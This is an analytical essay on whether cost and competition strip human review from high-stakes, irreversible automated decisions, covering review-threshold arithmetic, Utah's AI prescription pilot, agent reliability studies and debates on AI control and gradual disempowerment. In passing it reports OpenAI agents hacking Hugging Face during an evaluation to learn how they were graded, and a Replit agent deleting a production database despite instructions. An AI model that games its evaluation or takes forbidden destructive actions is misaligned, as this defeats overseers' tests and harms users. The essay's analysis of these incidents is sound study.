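# Does cost pressure to remove human review extend to high-stakes, irreversible decisions?

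## When it pays to have a person check a machine's decision

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks what a machine proposes to do before the machine does it. Banks, hospitals, shops and armies all use some form of review. It costs money and takes time, and reviewers find less to correct as machines become more reliable, so whoever pays for the review has an ongoing reason to cut it. That pressure plainly removes review from small decisions, but it is less clear whether it does the same for decisions that can ruin or kill someone.

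The harm from a wrong decision varies widely. Suppose an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending messages or making payments) handles complaints for an online shop and approves a $20 refund the customer did not deserve. The shop loses $20. In Utah, an AI system built by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions under a pilot program that began in January 2026. The program covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression (*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). The state wants to spare clinicians routine work, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a wrong renewal can leave a patient on a drug that interacts badly with another one. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that eleven members of the state's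 medical licensing board gave that risk as a reason to halt the program.

Hardly anyone would pay an employee to check the refund, but most people would want a doctor to check the renewal. Simple arithmetic supports both instincts and also shows when the second is wrong.

### Review, stakes and irreversibility

Human review, strictly defined, means that a person examines a machine's proposed decision and can change or stop it before it takes effect. Unreviewed delegation means letting decisions take effect without that step. Public debate often conflates review with monitoring, in which a person watches a system as it operates and steps in if something looks wrong, and with auditing, in which a person examines decisions after they have taken effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, uses "human oversight" as the wider term.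 Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says that potentially the most consequential stage is the one at which an operator can intervene before an output takes effect.

In the Utah pilot, a physician checks each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, according to Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits. For the next 1,000, physicians check every renewal afterward, and then there is a monthly review until the contract ends. Only the first stage can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. A physician who finds one later can phone the patient, but the patient may already have taken the pills. In July 2026, according to Perrone, doctors were still reviewing every order, and the company running the pilot expected to move to full automation soon.

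The stakes of a decision are the loss if it is wrong, written L, whoever bears that loss. Sunstein (2008) complains in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that irreversibility remains poorly defined, since time runs one way and any loss is in a sense irreversible. A workable definition is that a decision is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them costs nearly as much as the original loss. By this definition, irreversibility comes in degrees.

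How much is at stake in a decision is separate from whether it can be undone. A company that pays a $200,000 invoice twice has made a large mistake, but an honest supplier will return the money. If an assistant deletes a blurred holiday photograph, the loss is permanent, but nobody will mind. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to rate each tool an agent can use on factors including reversibility and, separately, financial impact, and to have the agent pause or call a person before it uses a high-risk tool.

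### The review threshold

Suppose a machine gets a decision wrong with probability p, and a wrong decision costs L. Without review, the expected loss is pL. Now add a reviewer at a cost of c per decision. The reviewer catches a share k of the machine's errors, so an error survives with probability p(1 − k). The reviewer also spoils some decisions that the machine had right. Call the probability of that a, counted over all reviewed decisions. With review, the expected cost is

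c + [p(1 − k) + a]L.

Review pays when this comes to less than pL. Cancelling terms leaves

(kp − a)L > c.

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents, net of the loss that the reviewer causes. As long as kp is larger than a, dividing through gives a review threshold, the stakes above which a review saves more than it costs:

L* = c / (kp − a).

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives the same rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Lonkar proves that review lowers expected loss exactly when q < 1 − r_H − c/L, where q is the probability that the software has read a field correctly and r_H is the probability that an error remains after review. Substituting q = 1 − p and r_H = p(1 − k) + a gives the condition above. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra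 D, 2026) has a cruder version, in which people review every action if the expected harm of one action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and otherwise review none. This is the special case of a perfect reviewer (k = 1, a = 0), and it holds only if errors do not spread from one action to the next.

Suppose a review costs $5, about five minutes of work at $60 an hour, and the reviewer catches 80% of the machine's errors.

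| Machine's error rate (p) | Threshold if the reviewer adds no errors | Threshold if the reviewer spoils 0.04% of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $625 | $658 |
| 0.1% | $6,250 | $12,500 |
| 0.05% | $12,500 | none: review pays at no stakes |
| 0.01% | $62,500 | none: review pays at no stakes |

Even with a reviewer who adds no errors, the shop's agent would have to get more than 31% of $20 refunds wrong before a $5 check paid for itself. The case for checking the renewal is less clear than it looks. If, purely for illustration, a bad renewal loses $10,000 and the machine's error rate is 0.1%, a reviewer who never spoils a good decision is worth the cost, because the loss is above the $6,250 threshold. But if the reviewer spoils four decisions in ten thousand, the threshold rises to $12,500 and the check no longer pays for itself.

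L in this calculation is the whole loss. The operator who decides whether to pay for review may bear only part of it, because the law caps its liability or the harm falls on other people. An operator who counts only that part will stop reviewing too early.

### When the reviewer makes things worse

The right-hand column of the table shows, surprisingly, that review can fail to reduce losses or even increase them. With p at 0.05%, the reviewer catches four errors in every ten thousand decisions and introduces four, so the review costs $5 and brings no net benefit. With p at 0.01%, review adds $320 of expected loss on a million-dollar decision, in addition to its $5 cost. High stakes therefore favour review only while the reviewer catches more errors than they introduce. Once kp falls below a, raising L strengthens the case against that review.

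The formula multiplies the stakes by the reviewer's net contribution, so if that contribution is zero, review has no benefit however high the stakes. EDPS (2026), in a checklist on human intervention, instead asks for oversight in proportion to risk, with more formal and robust processes where people's rights are at high risk and lighter ones elsewhere. Yet EDPS had warned a year earlier that adding a human does not by itself produce better outcomes. One of its examples was a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. The catch rate k is therefore not fixed for a given reviewer, and can drop because the reviewer can already see the machine's answer.

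Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) state in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that handing a set of cases to a person raises overall accuracy if and only if the person is right more often than the machine on those cases. They tested this on a program that uses weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, a level that can harm salmon. By this condition, the reviewer would have to be right more than 93.05% of the time on the cases sent to review to raise overall accuracy. When they varied the reviewer's accuracy, the break-even point fell between 90% and 95%.

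Their study also shows the limits of the basic model, which treats every error as equally harmful. It used illustrative losses of 100 units for missing a day of dangerous heat on the river, three for a false alarm and one for a review. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "safe" is then worth checking once its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a prediction of "dangerous" only once that chance exceeds 33%. Wrongly renewing a prescription and wrongly withholding it also cause different harms, which a doctor reviewing renewals weighs against each other.

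Early results from Utah show how hard it is to measure any of these quantities in practice. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months, the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew. When they did not approve, they asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, one physician or the other found the renewal appropriate. So in roughly six cases out of a hundred, the first doctor held back a renewal that a second doctor accepted. Some of those pauses were surely sensible, but in others the reviewer may have obstructed a correct decision, which is what a stands for. The agreement rate does not distinguish between the two, and it came from Doctronic's own physicians. An organisation needs a more detailed record to know whether its reviewers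 help. Lonkar recommends recording separately the machine errors that a reviewer corrects, the ones that a reviewer accepts and the correct outputs that a reviewer needlessly changes.

When a review is too poor to justify its cost, a better one may be available. At a machine error rate of 0.05%, the $5 review never pays. But a $50 review by a specialist who catches 95% of errors and spoils only 0.001% of decisions would pay when more than about $107,500 is at stake. Above that figure, it makes more sense to replace a failing check with a more expensive one than to remove it. Organisations may not do so, however, because they are under pressure to cut costs.

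### What rising reliability does

If reviewers add no errors, the stakes needed to justify review are inversely proportional to the machine's error rate, p. A machine that errs a tenth as often needs ten times the stakes to justify the same review. If reviewers do add errors, the threshold rises faster than that as p falls, and once p reaches a/k, which is 0.05% in the worked example, no stakes are high enough to justify review. A decision can therefore stop being worth reviewing because the machine improved, even if its stakes haven't changed.

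Practitioners already plan to reduce human review of high-stakes decisions over time. OpenAI tells developers that sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as authorizing large refunds or making payments, should trigger human oversight "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". Under that advice, high stakes delay the removal of review but don't rule it out. Utah's schedule is similar, with physicians checking in advance for the first 250 patients and only afterwards from then on. The state also dealt with some of the riskier cases by taking several medicines off the list in response to safety concerns, including a drug for irregular heartbeat (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

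However, it takes many error-free trials to be confident that a machine is reliable. Lonkar gives the standard statistical bound. After n independent trials with no errors, one can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 2,995 error-free trials. In Utah, counting each patient as one trial, no errors in the first 250 patients would rule out only error rates above about 1.2%, and no errors in all 1,250 would rule out rates above about 0.24%. An operator who planned for a 1.2% error rate, and had the $5 reviewer from the table who adds no errors, would keep reviewing any decision with stakes above roughly $525. The machine might be far more accurate than that, but 250 patients are too few to show it, so a rule that ends review after 250 patients is not based on evidence of a very low error rate.

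The error rate also varies between decisions, so review can be limited to those most likely to be wrong. Suppose a machine errs on 0.1% of its decisions and can flag the 2% with the lowest confidence scores, which contain half of its errors. The error rate among the flagged cases is 2.5%, and the threshold for the $5 reviewer (again adding no errors) is $250. Among the rest, the error rate is about 0.05% and the threshold is $12,250. In the river study, a rule that sent only low-confidence predictions to a person reviewed 31% of days and cost 0.416 units a day. Having no review cost 0.596 units a day, and a cruder rule that reviewed three days in four cost 1.244.

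Such routing makes high stakes one of several reasons for review. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) develop a rule of this kind for AI agents that handle company purchasing. It calls in a person when the transaction is large, when past records contain too few similar situations, or when those records leave the next step unclear. A cheap but unfamiliar purchase can therefore be reviewed, while an expensive routine one is reviewed only if its value is high enough. The scheme depends on the agent's uncertainty being high when it is likely to be wrong. If the agent makes an error with full confidence on a familiar-looking purchase below the value limit, no person reviews it.

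### Why irreversibility is a reason to wait

The formula so far treats a $10,000 error that an auditor could reverse next week the same as one that nobody can ever reverse, unless we lower the loss, L, to account for the repair. Irreversibility also matters for timing.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked this out for the development of wild land. An owner who leaves a forest standing this year can still clear it next year, but clearing it is irreversible. If the owner will learn in the meantime what the forest is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value, because the owner can use that information when deciding later. Economists call this quasi-option value. It arises even for an owner who has no special dislike of risk and cares only about expected gains and losses.

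The argument also applies to small administrative decisions. Suppose a machine proposes to delete an archive of old files. Deleting it now saves $100 in storage, but there is a 1% chance that someone will need the files, at a loss of $8,000. The expected gain from deleting is $100 − $80 = $20, so an ordinary cost-benefit comparison favours deletion. Now suppose the company will learn within a month whether anyone needs the files. Waiting reduces the saving by $10, and the company then deletes the files only if nobody needs them. The expected gain from waiting is 99% of $90, or $89.10, more than four times as much. If the company could restore the files from a backup for $50, deleting at once would be worth $99.50, and waiting would have no advantage.

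According to Graham-Tomasi's *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (1985), an irreversible step should be taken now only if the gain from taking it now rather than a period later exceeds the expected loss from cases where one would want to reverse it. For the archive, deleting now rather than a period later gains $10. The expected loss is $79.10, which is 1% of $7,910 (the $8,000 minus the $90 that deletion would still save). Deletion therefore fails this test, even though it passed the ordinary one.

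This argument for waiting has limits. OECD's *Quasi-option value* stresses that it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, all three together. If no further information is coming, delay gains nothing. Waiting may also do harm, as it would to a patient who runs out of heart medication while a renewal waits in a queue. Few studies have measured how much the option to wait is worth. OECD cites one on tropical forest in Costa Rica, where the option justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary values right.

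Strictly, the argument also supports delay rather than human review. A bank could hold every large transfer for 24 hours without review and still gain some of the option value if the customer phones to report a fraud. A reviewer adds to this by seeking information that would not arrive unprompted, for instance by asking the patient whether anything has changed since the last prescription. A reviewer who approves immediately, using the same data the machine had, provides neither the delay nor the information.

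## The view that costly errors keep people in charge of consequential decisions

If human review is worth its cost only above some level of stakes, one might expect organisations to keep it above that level and drop it below. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest case for a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, with people and institutions steering it. They expect people to stay in control of consequential decisions, but mostly by means other than approving each one.

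### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has muddled the debate. They replace it with two concepts, capability, which is roughly what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to modify its environment. For example, a program that can prepare a flawless payment instruction has a capability, and it gains power when someone gives it the login to the company's bank account.

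Narayanan and Kapoor are responding to the fear that AI systems will gain more power as they become more capable, and that enough power will put them beyond human control. They accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely. People who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they work on alignment, which means making sure that even a powerful system does not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier, by keeping capable systems from gaining that power.

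They have two reasons. The first is that they consider alignment a brittle defence, because a model often lacks the context to tell a harmful request from a harmless one (their example is a phishing email). The second is that people control whether a capable system gains power, since somebody has to issue the login, set the spending limit or connect the agent to the database. Security engineers already follow a rule of least privilege, which gives a user or program only the access its task requires. In a September 2025 guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they added that such limits lie outside the AI system, so it cannot escape them by improving its own design.

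Control therefore depends on how carefully people grant access. Narayanan and Kapoor offer several reasons to think people will be careful.

### Why organisations would hold back

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption has historically been slow wherever errors have serious consequences. For an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, they compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, in areas such as criminal risk, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most of these systems used decades-old statistical methods, chiefly simple regressions with a few hand-picked variables. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this lag largely to safety, because developers struggle to foresee how a complex model will behave outside its tests. They cite a tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction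 to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

This evidence shows that organisations were slow to adopt complex models, but not that they kept a person involved in decisions. An insurer can also use a simple regression to reject applicants without human review.

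Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a machine will have to perform reliably on lesser decisions before anyone gives it consequential ones. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally and broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it rather than give it more important work. Where errors are dangerous, developers cannot let a system learn by making them freely, which is one reason self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop.

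The argument is about when people hand over consequential decisions, because a system that passes its trials is then given those decisions. Each success also lowers the error rate that the operator assumes, which raises the stakes above which a decision gets reviewed. So the process that Narayanan and Kapoor describe as a safeguard also leads a company to stop checking. Success on small tasks also may not carry over to large ones. A clean record on $20 refunds is weak evidence of how an agent will handle $2 million refunds, where the paperwork is different and people have more reason to deceive it.

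Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main thing keeping people in charge of consequential decisions, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". In terms of the review threshold, a firm that drops a worthwhile check loses more through errors than it saves in wages, so a rival that keeps the check can undercut it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, lends this some support, finding that the leading models are now so close in capability that competition is shifting toward cost, reliability and usefulness. But a firm competing on cost can also save money by cutting review. The argument also holds only as far as a firm bears the losses from its own errors, and Narayanan and Kapoor blame past races to the bottom on companies that could push the costs of poor safety onto others.

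Large decisions also come with controls that predate AI, "from financial controls to safety regulations". If a company requires two directors to sign any transfer above $100,000, that rule will also cover transfers proposed by an AI agent, unless somebody changes it. This is probably the most concrete part of the case. How much protection these controls give depends on who can change them, since a company can quickly rewrite its own signing policy but can't rewrite aviation law.

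Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the pressure to hand over more. They call letting AI complete tasks from end to end "an ever-present temptation". Doing so removes the points at which people specify and oversee the work, which makes the work harder to follow and control and raises the risk of accidents. They expect these risks to "act as a natural check against ceding too much control". But the check works only if someone foresees the accident or learns from suffering it, and when the decision is irreversible, only foresight can help the first victim.

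More recently, Narayanan has drawn the boundary differently. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes an interview in which Narayanan predicts that AI will do any task that someone can specify precisely, and that people will keep the loosely specified ones because of "unknown unknowns". This test doesn't depend on the stakes. AI would repay a $50 million bond on its due date, because that task is precisely specified, while people would still choose a present for a retiring colleague.

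### What they do not claim

None of this means that a person will approve each important action. Narayanan and Kapoor give a very limited role to human-in-the-loop control, which they define as a system in which a person must review and approve every AI decision or action. They argue that in most settings it greatly reduces the benefits of automation, and that either review then becomes nominal sign-off (formal approval from someone who lacks the time, information or power to change the decision) or a less safe competitor wins. They are therefore pessimistic about whether case-by-case approval can survive competition.

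Narayanan and Kapoor base their optimism on other forms of control. Auditors can examine a system before and periodically during its use. Monitoring lets a person step in when the system departs from expected behaviour. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a set limit. The Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading may have played a part, led to new circuit breakers in stock trading. Designers can also make actions reversible and build systems that pass uncertain or risky decisions to a person. For the few tasks that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, Narayanan and Kapoor would automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole.

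Only one of these methods, passing a decision to a person before it takes effect, is human review in the strict sense. Several of the others are least helpful for the most important decisions. A periodic audit can improve a system but can't stop a bad decision made between audits, and a fatal dose of a drug can't be made reversible. Fail-safes, tight permissions and escalation to a person provide most of the protection for decisions that are both large and irreversible.

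The authors also say where their argument may not hold. They leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. They allow that an arms race could reward whoever takes the most risk, and that a deployer could be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would come too late to help, for example if one AI agent ran almost every consumer device and lost everybody's data. Market discipline works better in transport, where people can easily trace a crash to a product, than in social media, where even researchers dispute what caused the harm. The authors expect some future uses of AI to resemble social media in this respect.

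They describe all this as the median outcome, without attaching probabilities. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote lecture at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) added that the framework holds unless a discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

### What they have revised

In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that achieving control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They partly retracted this in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), after hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how the evaluation graded them. Kapoor and Narayanan say that known control methods would have prevented this and that OpenAI had not taken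 adequate precautions. They concede that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions", and that controlling ever more capable agents is not a solved problem.

The concession weakens the business argument most. OpenAI is a leading developer with a reputation to lose and could have used known methods, but it still did not control its agents adequately. One could reply that this happened during testing, not in a product that customers were paying for, and Kapoor and Narayanan do say that their original essay paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. They also think the episode supports another of their expectations. The agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reaction was fierce. A natural check would begin this way, but it also requires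 companies to change what they do.

Kapoor and Narayanan now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how those companies govern themselves. The 2025 essay had already said that regulation should support market forces, but the new one relies on regulation much more. A month later, in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) attributed the industry's bias toward full automation partly to economic incentives. That fits poorly with the earlier expectation that the market would be the main force keeping people in control.

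### How reliable agents are

If organisations wait for systems to become reliable before trusting them, it matters how reliable the systems are. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured this for agents built on 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on work such as web browsing and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service and has agents issue refunds and change bookings. The agents attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were.

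They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, a division that borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering. One measure of consistency is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of repeated runs of a task in which the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds in all five of five runs scores 1, and one that succeeds in four scores 0.36. Predictability covers calibration (whether the agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks on which it is 80% confident) and discrimination (whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails).

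Princeton researchers found that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Their public scoreboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, averages the results over two tests. Three of its 15 agents show the pattern.

| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Discrimination (0.5 = chance) | Tasks with no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
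| Most reliable | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 98% |
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 99% |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 67% |

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers defined reliability. They designed the measures so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise them. An agent that fails every time counts as perfectly consistent, which is how the least accurate agent scores 0.80 for consistency. Whether the gain in reliability looks small also depends on the scale. From the least accurate agent to the most reliable one, the shortfall from perfect reliability falls by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13, while the failure rate falls from 83% to 25%. On this comparison, reliability clearly improves, though less than accuracy does.

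The discrimination scores matter more for human review, because sending only low-confidence cases to a person works only if the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong. When a task the most accurate agent completed was paired with one it failed, the agent was more confident about the completed task only 54% of the time. A company that used this agent's confidence to choose cases for human review would do little better than choosing at random.

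Newer models have not clearly narrowed the gap. The final version of the paper added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All four were noticeably more accurate, but reliability improved only slightly on τ-bench, and on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its reliability as 0.79 on one test and 0.89 on the other. The tracker still had no later models in late November 2026. Toloka's *gpt 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting*, a vendor's own test, scored GPT-5.6 below GPT-5.5, including on repeated runs, but Toloka tested the two models at different times and cannot rule out other changes in the services behind them. These results may soon be out of date. Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that the capability gap protects against an AI takeover for now but "won't stay open forever".

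In *New Paper*, an account of their first results, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that an agent acting alone in high-stakes settings needs to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before it no longer matters that its remaining failures are unpredictable. They doubt that language-model agents are on track to reach that level. They concede that a straight-line projection of the trend would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before.

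If a reviewer costs $5 per decision, catches 80% of errors and adds none, an 80% accurate agent is worth checking on any decision with more than about $31 at stake. At 99.9% accuracy the threshold is $6,250, and at 99.999% it is $625,000. Many companies make decisions larger than that, so a check could be worth its cost even at 99.999% accuracy. But the reviewer would then have to turn fewer than eight correct decisions in a million into errors, or the check would do more harm than good. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent was that accurate would also take about 300,000 error-free trials. Few organisations will ever make that many consequential decisions, so most will have to rely on evidence from smaller ones.

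These benchmarks are least informative about rare, very harmful errors. Rabanser and colleagues report that recent models break rules far less often than older ones, and that most violations are mild. Wrong charges and refunds are the most common violations. But their severity scale gives the worst violation only four times the weight of the mildest, whereas *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes agents' failures as mostly benign and occasionally catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1%.

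They also recommend that the required reliability rise with the agent's autonomy. For example, programmers widely use imperfect coding assistants because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. This is advice to deployers, and some have already given agents more autonomy than it would allow. The same paper cites a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Somebody had given the agent the power to delete the database before it had shown that it could follow those instructions.

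### What the view predicts

This position has so many qualifications that it is hard to test. If a bank stopped reviewing large transfers, Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that auditing had replaced review, that the bank had good reason to trust the software, or that the bank was in an arms race. Deciding in advance what their position predicts would make it easier to test.

On this view, AI adoption should be slow in consequential tasks, even without regulation. "AI as Normal Technology" reported in April 2025 that there had been no rapid adoption in such tasks so far, and named the speed of adoption as a key thing to track. Utah's prescription pilot, which plans to move away from prior human review, could count against this view.

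If this view is right, organisations that stop reviewing high-stakes decisions will first put another safeguard in place, such as a long record on similar but smaller tasks, a spending limit, a fail-safe or a way to undo the result. Machines with the same error rate will get tighter permissions as the stakes rise. Firms that skip these steps will lose money, customers or their licences, as Narayanan and Kapoor say has happened with self-driving cars, and the surviving firms will tighten their controls after accidents. Exceptions will be concentrated among armies, competitors in arms races, very large deployers and makers of products whose harms are hard to trace.

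The view would be seriously weakened if ordinary companies let machines make large, irreversible decisions without any of these protections, and kept doing so after suffering losses. A simpler claim, that people will keep approving decisions above some level of stakes, is easier to refute because it fails if organisations routinely remove human approval from high-stakes decisions, whatever they put in its place. Narayanan and Kapoor do not make that simpler claim, so evidence against it would not by itself refute them.

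## The view that competition removes review at every level of stakes

Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms that control their AI systems poorly to do worse in the market. Several other writers expect careful firms to do worse, because waiting for a person to approve each decision makes a company slower and more expensive than competitors that don't. If these other writers are right, high stakes may delay the loss of human review but won't prevent it.

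### Three versions of the argument

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if AI kept improving, with no sudden jump in ability and no AI system plotting to seize power. They think economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. That dependence weakens as machines become the more competitive choice for the work. Decision-makers will face pressure to use fewer people, and those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Companies that keep strict human oversight would probably be at a significant competitive disadvantage, and so might states that rely on people for defence or regulation.

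They add that employers face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes when they hire people, and that few of these apply to AI systems. Firms and workers who expect machines to take over a task also stop investing in the skill. This could weaken review directly, since a bank that stops training credit officers may have nobody able to check the machine's lending decisions in ten years.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts more weight on pace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They imagine AI systems that first write emails, then run projects and departments, and finally manage supply chains too large for anyone to follow. They argue that once AI sets the pace, a firm needs more AI to keep up, and a manager who insists on understanding each decision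 holds it back. Firms replace such managers without anyone intending to surrender authority. People then lose the skills needed to take back control, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down a power grid.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. Narayanan and Kapoor had inferred slow adoption from cases such as hospital software for predicting sepsis. The AI Futures Project objects that these are the most conservative adopters, and that the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital needs a budget, an official decision, IT staff and training sessions to adopt a sepsis tool, while a doctor can start consulting a chatbot immediately without asking anyone.

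They also think that AI labs, governments and militaries matter far more than other adopters. If those three move quickly, slow adoption by hospitals makes little difference. They value human control while AI remains near human level, because it gives people more time, but they expect it to fail against much more capable systems.

### The premises

These authors' arguments all extend beyond human review, and Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with people's influence over whole societies. Applied to review, their shared reasoning is roughly as follows.

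1. AI systems will come to make a growing range of decisions at least as well as people do, and faster or more cheaply.
2. For those decisions, human review will cost an organisation more, in wages and delay, than it saves that organisation in errors.
3. An organisation that drops review will therefore have an advantage over one that keeps it.
4. That advantage will drive out or convert the organisations that keep review before errors ruin the ones that dropped it.
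5. No regulator, court, insurer or treaty will stop this.
6. All of this applies to high-stakes, irreversible decisions as well as to small ones.

The conclusion is that review disappears at every level of stakes. Premise 3 follows from premise 2 wherever organisations compete. The other premises are empirical, and the evidence for them is uneven. Researchers can test whether a machine decides as well as a person on a given task. It is harder to establish whether careful firms lose out. Kulveit and colleagues say this is likely, but don't name a company that has suffered for keeping its reviewers. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates institutions that treat human judgement as a costly bottleneck, but a simulation can't show that real institutions will treat it that way.

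### What competition does to the review threshold

The basic formula for the review threshold, L* = c / (kp − a), counts only the reviewer's fee, c. Competition adds a cost of delay, because customers may go to a rival that answers at once. If each review loses the firm an average of d in business, the threshold becomes

L* = (c + d) / (kp − a).

Suppose a machine errs on 0.1% of decisions, and a reviewer who costs $5 per decision catches 80% of those errors and adds none. Without competition, review is worth its cost when an error would lose the firm more than $6,250. If competition adds a delay cost of $45 per decision, that threshold rises to $62,500. Many more decisions then go unreviewed, but the firm still has reason to check one where an error would lose it $1 million. A fixed cost of delay therefore cannot remove review at every level of stakes.

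A cost of delay that grows with the stakes can. Suppose delay costs a share δ of whatever is at stake. Review then pays only if

(kp − a − δ)L > c,

and if δ is larger than kp − a, it never pays. With the same machine and reviewer, let δ be 0.1%. On a $10 million decision, the reviewer prevents an expected loss of $8,000, but the delay costs $10,000. At $100 million, both figures are ten times larger and review is still a bad bargain. This could happen in a market where prices move while someone reads the order.

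An arms race could also lead people to drop human review. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that officials racing a rival state to build advanced AI might accept more than a 10% risk of losing control if falling behind seemed just as bad. Higher stakes would then also make waiting more dangerous. Elsewhere they call thorough human review a final backstop for automated AI research, and note that it limits machines to human speed.

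Narayanan and Kapoor think speed rarely matters this much, saying in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that most areas of work do not call for fast reactions or high-speed calculation. That is true of the work itself, but competition rewards being faster than a rival. A borrower doesn't need a mortgage decision within a second but may still accept the first offer to arrive.

Competition also removes review at every level of stakes if reviewers make decisions worse. According to *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), from *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, AI systems working alone can outperform doctors who have access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. A clinic that dropped review for such tasks would gain accuracy as well as speed, so competitors that copied it would not be sacrificing quality. But the article cautions that these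 studies don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. Written test cases usually supply the relevant facts, while a real patient may forget to mention a drug until somebody asks.

### Taking advice is different from dropping review

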